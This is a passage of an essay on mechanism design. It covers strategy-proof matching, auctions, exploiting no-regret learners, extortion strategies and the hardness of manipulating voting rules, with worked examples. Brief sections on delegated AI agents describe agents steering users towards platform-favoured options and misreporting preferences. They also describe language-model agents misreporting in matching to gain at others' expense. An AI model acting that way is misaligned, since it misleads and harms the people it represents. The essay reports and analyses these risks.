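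In the experiment with parents, no misreport under deferred acceptance helped the parent who made it, and few changed anyone's place. The example with Jonas shows why most mistakes were harmless. If he lists B first out of misplaced caution, he still gets B, because Ines would have taken A anyway. His mistake hurts him only if Ines drops out. Freer and colleagues conclude that deferred acceptance protects families both by making manipulation unprofitable and by making most failed attempts harmless. The second protection isn't part of the theorem, and it may be weaker in other settings.

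More surprisingly, participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less honest under every rule, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain misreporting. They still got slightly better places under deferred acceptance. The rule prevents clever families from gaining by strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that families of different abilities will do equally well.

### Making the best move easier to see

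People may misreport because it is hard to see that honesty is best. Showing that Maria's best bid was 100 took a table comparing it with other bids in four different cases. Someone who doesn't work through each case might think she should bid 110, since that improves her chance of winning and she might still pay only 60.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defines a strategy as obviously dominant if, from the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A sealed bid of 100 fails this test because its worst result is winning nothing, while the best result of bidding 110 is winning at a low price.

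Now suppose the auctioneer uses a rising clock, and each bidder stays in or drops out as the price goes up. When the price is 60, Maria gains nothing by dropping out. If she stays in and plans to leave at 100, at worst she also gains nothing. Once the price passes 100, staying in can only lose her money. She never has to imagine what her rivals might have done, although the two auctions are strategically equivalent.

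Li tested the difference on 144 students, in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds with a rising clock. He measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played the dominant strategy. The students also played a game in which each received one of four cash prizes, in order of priority. In one version they submitted a ranked list of the prizes in advance, and in the other they picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came.

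| Result | Sealed bids or lists | Rising clock or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
| Same game played once, for larger prizes | 40% | 8% |

A winning bidder could expect to make only about $4 if everyone played correctly, so the errors under sealed bids were large. More strikingly, 29% of the lists submitted in the prize game put the prizes in the wrong order, though nobody needs theory to know that $1.25 is better than $1.00. Errors were no less common when 404 new participants played for prizes twelve times as large.

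The experiment doesn't show exactly why the simpler formats worked. Bidders in the clock auction may have done better partly because they could see how many rivals remained, which bidders in the sealed-bid auction could not. Li calls the evidence preliminary.

A rising clock also partly protects Maria from a dishonest seller, who can't place a fake bid just below her limit because he doesn't learn it in advance. Fake rivals can still push up the price, but staying in until 100 remains her best strategy. Li proves more generally that the obviously strategy-proof rules are the ones that work even if each participant can hold the organiser only to promises whose breach that participant could detect.

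Li cites a proof by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski that for some school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof procedure gives the same results as deferred acceptance. Where schools use such priorities, families would still have to trust that ranking schools honestly is best.

### Sending an AI agent instead

If people make mistakes under strategy-proof rules, they could let AI agents submit their lists and bids. Under deferred acceptance, Jonas's agent would only need to learn that he prefers A to B and B to C, and report that. Even if Karim's agent were a hundred times more capable and could predict every other list in the city, it couldn't gain by misreporting his preferences.

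Under immediate acceptance, the same prediction would be useful. Karim's agent would notice that B was within reach, and Jonas would need an agent good enough to see the threat. Even if every family had a perfect strategist, no pupil in Pathak and Sönmez's model would do better in equilibrium than under deferred acceptance with honest lists. If some families had better agents than others, the gap between sophisticated and sincere families would return.

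*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes between agents that people bring to a market and agents that the platform lends them. In a presentation of the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) note that lent agents remove the worry about being outclassed, while agents that people bring themselves could lead to an arms race that puts users off. A strategy-proof rule removes the strategic part of that race, so families could bring their own agents without needing the best one available.

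An agent must still know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that users may be unable to state their preferences fully, and that agents may misinterpret them. The researchers expect these problems to matter more for complicated choices. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, such as the commute, the neighbourhood and the local schools. Deferred acceptance can't correct such errors. If Jonas's agent wrongly concludes that he prefers C to B, the rule will use that incorrect ranking.

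On the other hand, agents could make deferred acceptance practical in more places. Shahidi and colleagues explain that job and dating platforms rarely use it because people would have to rank huge numbers of options. An agent could build that ranking from a written description of what someone wants and patterns in their past choices.

An agent may also fail to serve its user's interests, especially if a platform provides it, since it may steer users towards options that benefit the platform. A strategy-proof rule makes this easier to detect. If Jonas tells his agent that he prefers A and it lists B first, something has gone wrong. Under immediate acceptance, listing B first could be a good tactic, so Jonas would have trouble telling whether the agent was acting in his interest.

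An agent may also be honest with its user but misreport the user's preferences to try to get a better result. In the experiment with parents, the most able participants reported their preferences least truthfully, and Boston's own school guide used to advise families to consider less popular schools for a better chance at their first choice. An agent that learned this kind of advice could keep following it under deferred acceptance, where it can hurt the user but never help. A simple program that submits the user's true ranking would be safer.

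Delegation can also undo the benefit of a rising clock. If Maria sends an agent to the auction, she has to tell it her limit in advance, unless it asks her at each price whether to continue. Setting that limit is the same decision as choosing a sealed bid, and she may get it wrong for the same reasons.

Finally, a better agent can help its user form better preferences. It might discover that C has just hired an excellent music teacher, and a family that cares about music would then list C first. Families with weaker agents would submit honest lists based on poorer information, and deferred acceptance would assign them schools using those lists.

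## How much can a better strategist take in repeated play?

When the same participants play repeatedly, a weaker one can learn from past results, and a stronger one can choose its moves to shape what the weaker one learns. Game theorists call the weaker player a learner and the stronger one an optimizer. Alice was an optimizer when she worked out Bob's tastes from the pieces of cake he chose. How much an optimizer can take depends heavily on how the learner learns, and in some games a player who can't adapt at all does better than one who can.

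### Learning without regret

A learner's regret is the gap between what she earned and what she would have earned by using the best single action in every round. Suppose Maria bids for advertising space on 100 days and gains €40 in total. If bidding €3 every day against the same rival bids would have gained her €55, and no other fixed bid would have done better, her regret is €15. In symbols, let *r*(*i*, *t*) be what action *i* would earn in round *t*, and let *i*ₜ be the action she takes. Then

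regret = maxᵢ Σₜ *r*(*i*, *t*) − Σₜ *r*(*i*ₜ, *t*).

A no-regret algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, whatever the other side does, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Many popular no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose an action whose total reward so far is at or near the highest. Formally, if action *i*'s total trails another action's by more than γ*T*, the algorithm picks *i* with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows. One example is multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards the actions with the highest total reward.

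This protects a weaker player less than it seems to. Regret compares Maria's result with what a fixed action would have earned against her opponent's actual moves, and the opponent may have chosen those moves to exploit the way she learns.

### A seller who plans around the buyer's method

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a better strategist can gain. A seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth €0.25 to him in half of the rounds, €0.50 in a quarter and €1 in the remaining quarter, so the whole surplus averages €0.50 per round. A seller who posts one fixed price can earn at most half of that. A price of €0.25 sells in every round, €0.50 in half of them and €1 in a quarter, so each earns an average of €0.25 per round.

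Now suppose the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, with separate running totals for each value the item can have to him. In each round he can pass or take the item, and he learns the price only if he takes it. The seller charges nothing in the first half of the game and €1 in the second. Over 1,200 rounds, this happens:

| Value to the buyer | Rounds with this value | Gain in the free half | Items bought at €1 | Final gain |
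|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.25 | 600 | €75 | 100 | €0 |
| €0.50 | 300 | €75 | 150 | €0 |
| €1 | 300 | €150 | 150 | €150 |

When the item is worth €0.50 to him, the buyer loses €0.50 on each paid purchase. But the running total for "take the item" is €75 by then, so it stays ahead of passing until the very end. When the item is worth €0.25, he loses €0.75 each time and stops after 100 paid purchases. The seller earns €400, compared with €300 from the best fixed price. The buyer keeps €150, but would have kept €300 at a fixed price of €0.25. Yet he has no regret, because neither always passing nor always buying would have done better at any of the three values.

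The seller can take nearly everything by staggering many free trials. In a game of 1,000 rounds, option 1 might be free for 100 rounds and cost €1 after that. Option 2 gives nothing for 100 rounds, is free for the next 90, and then costs €1. Option 3's trial begins when option 2's ends and lasts 81 rounds, and so on.

A buyer who always values the item at €0.25 has a running total of €25 from option 1 by round 100. After that, option 1's total falls by €0.75 per round while option 2's rises by €0.25, so option 2 overtakes it after 25 rounds. The buyer pays €1 in each of those rounds, then uses option 2 for free until its trial ends. By then option 2 has a total of €22.50, and he pays for about 22 rounds while option 3 catches up. Over the whole game he pays €1 in roughly a quarter of the rounds, or about €0.25 per round, which is all the item is worth to him. A buyer who values it at €0.50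 pays in roughly half of the rounds. The seller takes at least 81% of the surplus in a long enough game with 22 trials of this kind, and can get as close to all of it as he likes by using shorter and more numerous trials.

The seller can fix this schedule in advance and offer it to everyone without learning what the item is worth to any of them. He only has to know that buyers follow their running totals. Competition between buyers doesn't necessarily protect them either, since *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) describes an auction that takes the full expected value from several mean-based buyers at once.

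Real auctions rarely offer such strange options. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, bidding more than an item is worth never helps, and a buyer who rules out such bids is harder to exploit. In the example, the seller could then earn at most €350, by using a minimum price that falls over time. The seller's advantage also depends on being able to set and vary the prices. Changing the rules rarely, as Buterin advises, would help because a mean-based buyer facing one fixed price soon learns when to buy. But Braverman and colleagues point out that search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum prices for advertisers. They also cite research finding that most bidders in Bing's advertising auctions behaved much like no-regret learners.

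A better learning method protects the buyer even from the strange schedule. In the rounds where the item was worth €0.50 to him, he ended with nothing. If he had behaved in those rounds as he did when it was worth €0.25, he would have stopped buying at round 800 and kept €50. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also learns from this comparison, and prove that no schedule earns noticeably more against it than the best fixed price.

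### A simple method that limits any opponent

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends these results from sales to two-player games in general. Its benchmark is the optimizer's Stackelberg value, which is what he would get if he publicly committed to a possibly random strategy and the learner then played her best reply.

Against a no-regret learner, the optimizer can secure nearly as much per round as he would get by committing to his best strategy in advance. This holds if none of the learner's actions is redundant, meaning that some mix of her other actions always does at least as well. He plays the commitment strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply he wants is clearly her best one, and she soon settles on that reply.

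Whether he can get more depends on her algorithm. In the following game, adapted slightly from theirs, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle and the optimizer loses 2. If he plays Bottom half the time or less, none of her replies gives him more than 0 on average.

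Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. A mean-based learner first learns to play Left. After the switch, Left's small positive total disappears within a few rounds. Middle now earns 1 per round, but its total starts at −500 and doesn't reach 0 until the end of the game. Right's total is 0, the highest of the three, so the learner plays Right almost to the end. The optimizer earns 2 per round in the second half, or about 1 per round overall.

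The learner earns about 0 and has almost no regret, since no single action would have earned noticeably more over the whole game. But if she had played Middle every time she played Right, she would have gained nearly 500. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It takes each action she used and asks what the best replacement would have earned in those same rounds:

swap regret = max_π Σₜ [*r*(π(*i*ₜ), *t*) − *r*(*i*ₜ, *t*)],

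where π names a replacement for every action.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the optimizer's average payoff can't stay above his Stackelberg value. Low swap regret means that in the rounds where she played Right, for example, no other action would have done noticeably better against the optimizer's mix of moves in those rounds. Right was therefore close to a best reply to that mix, and by definition the optimizer can't earn more than his Stackelberg value when she plays a best reply. The same holds for each of her other actions. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if she has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

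A weaker participant can limit a better strategist's gains by using a learning algorithm with no swap regret. Against such a learner, the optimizer can't do better in the long run than if he had announced his strategy at the start. The learner doesn't have to predict the optimizer, know his payoffs or match his planning, and there is an efficient way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

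But the better strategist may still do very well. His Stackelberg value is at least as high as his payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and often higher. In cut-and-choose, the cutter's Stackelberg value is the entire surplus. The learner's protection can also take a long time to take effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the better strategist's advantage shrinks very slowly, so a learner might lose a good deal before then.

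Researchers have recently studied games where minimizing swap regret isn't enough or takes too much computation. When players have private information, as Braverman's buyer does, or take several turns within each game, the learner needs a stronger guarantee. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) notes that minimizing full swap regret is computationally intractable in these richer games. It also describes an alternative that efficient algorithms can minimize, called profile swap regret, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies an optimizer who faces several learners at once. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer who receives advice about which algorithm the learner is using.

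### Lying to your own agent

A user who leaves repeated bidding to a learning agent must tell it what the item is worth. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that the user can do better by misreporting that value, even in a second-price auction, where honesty seems the obvious policy.

In one simulation, two agents, each bidding for a user, used multiplicative weights in a long series of second-price auctions. One user valued the item at €1 and the other at €0.50. The first user's agent soon won every auction, as it should, but it paid about €0.27 on average instead of €0.50. The losing agent earned nothing from any bid up to €0.50, so it had no reason to prefer a bid of €0.50 to one of €0.10, and its bids ended up spread over that whole range.

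Now suppose the item is worth €0.40 to Maria and €0.50 to her rival. Her agent always loses if she reports her true value, but if she tells it the item is worth €1 to her, it wins nearly every time at about €0.27, and she gains about €0.13 per auction.

Vickrey's proof is still correct, but it assumes the rival's bids stay fixed. In repeated auctions, the rival's agent learns from Maria's wins that its own bids make no difference, and this lowers the prices she pays later. Against a simple program that bid €0.50 every time, exaggerating would only have lost her money.

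First-price auctions have the opposite result. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern, the user with the higher value wins and pays roughly the other's value. The users are effectively in a second-price auction, so neither gains by misleading their own agent.

Some users may gain a lot from misreporting in more complicated auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied a first-price auction for two advertising slots, with two users who valued a click equally. When both were honest with their agents, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium with misreporting, one user exaggerated as much as possible, the other understated somewhat, and the auctioneer received 11%. In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), they analyze the incentives of users of learning agents in games generally.

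An auctioneer can try to restore honest bidding by giving the losing agent feedback to learn from. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) considers occasionally replacing the second-price auction with a different truthful one, chosen at random, in which a low bidder's bid can affect that bidder's result. These rounds speed up learning but lose revenue, so the auctioneer has to balance the two. This approach may not work if agents can also pay one another. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the user with the highest value can have their agent pay the others a tiny amount so that they learn to bid zero.

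Users also choose which agent to send, and their choices can leave both sides worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an invented example of two parties negotiating a contract. Each can use an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. If both use expensive models without the tool, their payoffs are 3.91 and 4.23. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. With cheap models, the tool raises the second party's payoff by only 0.05 and lowers the first's by 0.72. Banning the tool raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second party slightly worse off.

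### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Theorists had studied the repeated version for decades when William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can control how the two players' payoffs relate. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a strategy that looks only at the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run averages, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to enforce

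own average − 1 = χ × (opponent's average − 1),

where χ is greater than 1.

Suppose χ is 3. The extortioner can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the opponent did, and never after both defected. If the opponent always defects, both average 1. If the opponent always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. Cooperation is therefore the opponent's best reply, but the extortioner gains three times as much from it. The opponent can always secure 1 by defecting, so extortion determines only how the two divide the payoffs above that level.

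People give in to extortion in some conditions. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computers that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may be more willing to punish a human extortioner, because they might hope to change that person's mind.

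The extortioner can be a very simple program that remembers only one round, so its success is not evidence of greater intelligence. It does need an opponent who keeps looking for the best reply. If both players use the strategy, they average a payoff of 1 each.

### When the limited player wins

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, had already shown that a player's limits can be an advantage. In their model, an unrestricted player faces one limited to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state.

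*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* also assumes that the automaton can get from any state to any other. This rules out a machine that punishes one early mistake forever, so the unlimited player can experiment, work out how the machine behaves, and then play the best reply. This is a dominant strategy because it works against every machine of this kind. But it also makes him predictable, so the limited player can choose a machine to which the best reply is generous, which the paper calls blackmail.

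A machine with four states can do this in the prisoner's dilemma. It normally defects in one round, cooperates in the next, and then repeats the cycle, as long as the opponent cooperates throughout. If he defects while it is defecting, it waits and defects again. If he defects while it is cooperating, it demands three rounds of cooperation, defecting in each, before it cooperates again. An opponent who goes along with the cycle gets 0 and 3 in turn, or 1.5 on average. Betraying the machine whenever it cooperates gives him 5 every four rounds, or 1.25, and always defecting gives him 1. A perfectly rational opponent therefore pays up:

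| Fixed strategy | Its average payoff | The adapting player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| The four-state machine | 4.00 | 1.50 |

In each row the adapting player gives the best reply, so greater intelligence wouldn't help him. He does worse because the other side has fixed its strategy and he hasn't. Braverman's seller benefits from the same asymmetry, since he fixes his schedule and lets the buyer adapt. But that buyer was making a mistake that a better learning method could have corrected, while the player who pays the machine is already making the best choice he has left.

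Blackmail also requires a shared gain that the limited player can threaten to destroy, and a zero-sum game has none. Gilboa and Samet show that in such a game the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton down to its floor. For example, a machine that follows a fixed pattern in rock-paper-scissors will eventually lose nearly every round, while a player who rolls a die breaks even.

Having more memory doesn't guarantee an advantage in a repeated zero-sum game if the other player can choose a strategy unpredictably. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies two players who must each play through a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. If one player's automaton is only polynomially larger than the other's (the square or cube of its size, say), the advantage disappears as both automata grow. The advantage lasts only if the larger automaton is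 exponentially larger.

The other crucial assumption is that only the limited player can commit. If the capable player could commit to refusing unequal terms, the four-state machine would earn 1 per round instead of 4, and the player who chose it would do better with a fairer machine. *Outlearning extortioners* applies this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Its "unbending" strategies don't give in to an extortioner, so an extortioner who adapts has a reason to share more fairly.

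A person may also find it hard to stick to a threat as rigidly as an automaton does, because a person can reconsider. A capable opponent who expects them to relent may simply wait. The game must also be long enough for the opponent to discover the terms and benefit from accepting them. Gilboa and Samet's result concerns payoffs in the limit, where losses from experimenting no longer matter. In a game of twenty rounds, the opponent might never learn which moves the automaton rewards, and both players could end up with little more than mutual defection would have given them.

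## Does it still help that manipulation is hard to compute?

A dominant strategy protects weaker participants well, but one isn't possible in most elections. In 1989, researchers proposed instead choosing voting rules under which a profitable false ballot exists but is too hard to find. This defence depends on voters' computational limits, so a much more capable voter might overcome it.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

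Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a ranked voting rule that doesn't use chance is manipulable if at least three candidates can win and no single voter dictates the result. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) defines a rule as manipulable if, for at least one collection of honest rankings, some voter could get a winner she prefers by changing only her own ballot.

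Almost every voting rule in use meets these conditions. Two exceptions are majority voting between two candidates, where only two outcomes are possible, and dictatorship, where the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters.

Voting rules that use chance can also remove the incentive to manipulate. *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) describes one that draws two candidates at random and elects whichever of them most voters rank higher. Honest voting is a dominant strategy because, whichever pair is drawn, a voter wants her ballot to support the candidate she prefers. But the rule often elects poor candidates. With ten candidates, one who would beat all the others head to head wins only a fifth of the time.

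The theorem shows only that a profitable false ballot exists in some election, not how often this happens or how hard the ballot is to find.

### A false ballot that pays

Under the Borda count with four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. Suppose Maria sits on a committee of five:

| Voter | Honest ranking | A | B | C | D |
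|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Karim | B, A, D, C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ines | A, B, D, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Peter | C, B, A, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **12** | **5** | **2** |

B wins by one point. If Maria instead submits A, C, D, B, then B drops to 10 points, A still has 11, and her favourite wins.

Bob can respond by submitting B, C, D, A. That takes A down to 9 points, and B wins again with 10. If Karim and Ines also move their favourite's main rival to last place and put C second, C wins with 11 points, although both of them like C least. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) describe a similar case in *AI's War on Manipulation*, set in an invented country, where the supporters of two leading options try to outwit each other and elect a third that only 7 of 209 voters wanted most.

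### Making the false ballot hard to find

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick were looking for rules that resist manipulation, but as Faliszewski and Procaccia recount, their first result in 1989 was that many rules don't. If a voter knows all the other ballots, a simple procedure finds a successful false ballot whenever there is one:

1. Put the candidate you want to elect in first place.
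2. In the next place, put any remaining candidate who can take it without stopping yours from winning.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no candidate fits, no ballot will work.

Maria puts A first, which gives A 11 points. Putting B second would give it 12, so she puts C second. Putting B third would tie it with A, so she puts D third and B last. The procedure works for every rule that awards points by position, and for Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins.

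Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick then proved that manipulation is NP-hard under a version of Copeland's rule with an elaborate tie-break. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for single transferable vote. The single-winner version, also called instant runoff, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to their next choices. One changed ballot can alter the first elimination and, through it, every later one, so a voter can't safely fill in her ballot one place at a time.

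A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems are NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that none of them has a fast method that solves every case, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every fast method of manipulating single transferable vote must fail in some elections, though those elections might be rare.

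The proofs also require the number of candidates to grow without limit. With five candidates there are only 120 possible ballots, so a voter who knows how everyone else voted can try them all. With ten there are 3.6 million, which is still easy for a computer. With twenty, trying every ballot would take 77 years at a billion per second, though the voter may have a faster method.

Manipulation by a coalition can be hard to compute with far fewer candidates. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang studied elections in which some votes count for more than others, as in shareholder votes. For most of the voting rules they examined, working out how a coalition should vote is NP-hard with only three or four candidates.

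### How rare are the hard cases?

Conitzer and Sandholm found a method that often works under any rule whose winner a computer can calculate quickly. The manipulators try any set of ballots and note who wins. Then they rank that winner last and try each of the other candidates in first place until the result changes. In Maria's election, her honest ballot elects B, and any ballot with A first and B last elects A.

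The method always succeeds if the manipulators can elect exactly two different candidates and if ranking one of them first and the other last is enough to keep the candidate ranked last from winning. So no quickly computed rule can be hard to manipulate in most cases if most of its manipulable elections meet both conditions.

Conitzer and Sandholm argue that sensible rules will usually meet both conditions, because ranking a candidate higher should normally help that candidate and close three-way races are much less likely than close two-way races. In simulations with three candidates and some agreement among voters, the share of manipulable elections that met both conditions approached 100% for all the common rules as the number of voters grew. With five candidates, the same was true for every rule except single transferable vote, an exception they attribute at least partly to their crude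 estimate for that rule.

*Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011) surveys the evidence on both sides. Walsh had tested single transferable vote a year earlier, using random ballots and ballots from real elections. In almost every case, a computer could easily find a way for one voter to manipulate the result, or prove that there was none.

Other researchers asked how often a voter would succeed by guessing. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, expanded a 2008 paper by Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan. They assume that all rankings are random, and calculate each voter's chance of gaining by switching to another random ballot. For three candidates and a rule that treats them all alike, these chances add up to at least

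*C* × ε²,

where *C* is a constant and ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. A randomly chosen voter's chance of success therefore shrinks no faster than one divided by the number of voters. This doesn't show that manipulation is easy to compute, since with three candidates there are only six ballots to try anyway.

*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the result to four or more candidates, and Mossel and Rácz extended it to rules that don't treat all candidates alike. These theorems show that some manipulations can be found even when manipulation is hard to compute, but the guaranteed chance of finding one is tiny. For five voters and four candidates, the chance guaranteed by Mossel and Rácz's formula is less than one in 10¹⁸⁵, though they didn't try to make the formula precise.

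Guessing can work far better than that in practice. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) generated 300 manipulable elections with five voters and three to five candidates. A random ballot gave the voter a better result than an honest one 22% of the time. The rate was 30% under single transferable vote, the rule with the famous hardness proof, and 13% under Borda. These rates would be lower across all elections, since many can't be manipulated.

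Faliszewski and Procaccia concluded in 2010 that all the work so far suggested no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate, but they didn't consider the question settled. Real voters' preferences are not random, so results that assume random rankings may not apply to them. Friedgut and colleagues add that a few voters might be able to find manipulations easily while most can't.

This last possibility is especially troubling when voters differ in ability. If Maria can find her false ballot and Bob can't find his, A wins. If both can, B wins, as it would if everyone voted honestly. A barrier that stops Bob but not Maria therefore makes him worse off than no barrier. But it isn't safe for everyone to manipulate either, since C won when Karim and Ines joined in.

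### Why cryptography can rely on hardness

Cryptography also relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but it needs them to be hard in nearly every case. To make a key for RSA, a widely used encryption system, a computer multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product. Anyone who can factor the product can read messages encrypted with that key, so a method that worked on even one key in a hundred would make RSA unsafe to use.

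Cryptographers can choose problems that have resisted every known method of attack, and use longer numbers as computers improve. With a simple secret key, each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so twenty extra bits offset a millionfold increase in speed. Election organisers can't choose voters' preferences to make manipulation hard to compute, and they can hardly add candidates for that purpose.

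The owner of an RSA key can easily decrypt messages that an outsider can't, because she knows the two primes used to make the key. An election organiser has no such advantage over a manipulator. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that if a program can compute the winner in a reasonable time, a manipulator can use the same program to test false ballots. They note that a rule could make manipulation hard by counting a ballot only if it contained the solution to a factoring problem. Honest voters would have to solve the problem too, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't consider this a satisfactory voting rule.

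Cryptography still depends on the assumption that even its most capable adversaries don't have a much better method. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. Longer keys can protect against an adversary that is merely faster, but perhaps not against one that discovers a new algorithm.

### What a more capable voter gains

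Faster search gives a manipulator little help in a small election, where an ordinary computer can already test every ballot. But a manipulator also has to know or guess how the others will vote. Maria's false ballot elected A because the rest of the committee voted honestly. If Bob, Karim and Ines had all cast their false ballots, hers would have elected C, while an honest ballot from her would have produced a tie between B and C.

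Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a voter can manipulate with partial information. They trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks did not receive the other voters' ballots, only summary information such as how many first choices each candidate had or which candidate in each pair had majority support.

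Large enough neural networks that knew only which candidate won in each pair profited from manipulating all eight rules in two of the three models of voters' preferences. The eight include Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate. Borda was especially vulnerable, and even fairly small networks learned to exploit it. Single transferable vote was much more resistant, although a voter who knew every ballot could manipulate it quite profitably. In the third model, where voters prefer candidates closer to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't profit under Nanson's rule or two others.

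Single transferable vote seems to be protected here mainly because voters don't know how the others will vote. The difficulty of the computation can't be the reason, since with at most six candidates there are only 720 possible ballots. An agent that could predict colleagues' ballots from their past votes and messages would therefore weaken the protection. The experiments don't show how such agents would fare against one another, because each election had only one strategic voter.

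Uncertainty can also make manipulation harder to compute. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that weighing all the possibilities by their probabilities can be intractable. A voter who plans only for the worst case may not need a full forecast, and can sometimes still find a manipulation quickly.

In a large election, even a perfect forecast is nearly useless to a single voter, because one ballot almost never changes the result. Faliszewski and Procaccia report that under many rules, a coalition almost always succeeds in manipulating the result if it is much larger than the square root of the number of other voters, and almost never if it is much smaller. With a million voters, that threshold is on the order of a thousand. The greater danger in large elections is an actor who can organise that many voters, or pose as them with false identities.

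### Evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence on whether language models can manipulate elections in this way. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this, using 300 elections that one voter can manipulate and 300 that one voter can't. A model is given its preferences, the voting rule and all the other ballots, and then votes. They have published only baselines, such as the random ballots, and they found no peer-reviewed results from language models on the same task.

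The closest evidence comes from a study of matching, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), in which language-model agents had full information about preferences and the number of places. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents who misreported got better matches, in some cases at others' expense. Under a more complicated variant of deferred acceptance, which can also be manipulated, misreporting often left them worse off. Complexity still gave some protection against these agents, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis of a few sets of preferences, and more capable models might do better.

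Designers can use machine learning too. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) trains neural networks to act as voting rules meant to cope with adversarial voters. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to a learned rule that is deterministic and meets the theorem's other conditions. A learned rule would also be much harder for voters to check than Borda's arithmetic, and it would conflict with Buterin's advice to keep neutral rules simple.

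## What if an agent finds moves the designers never considered?

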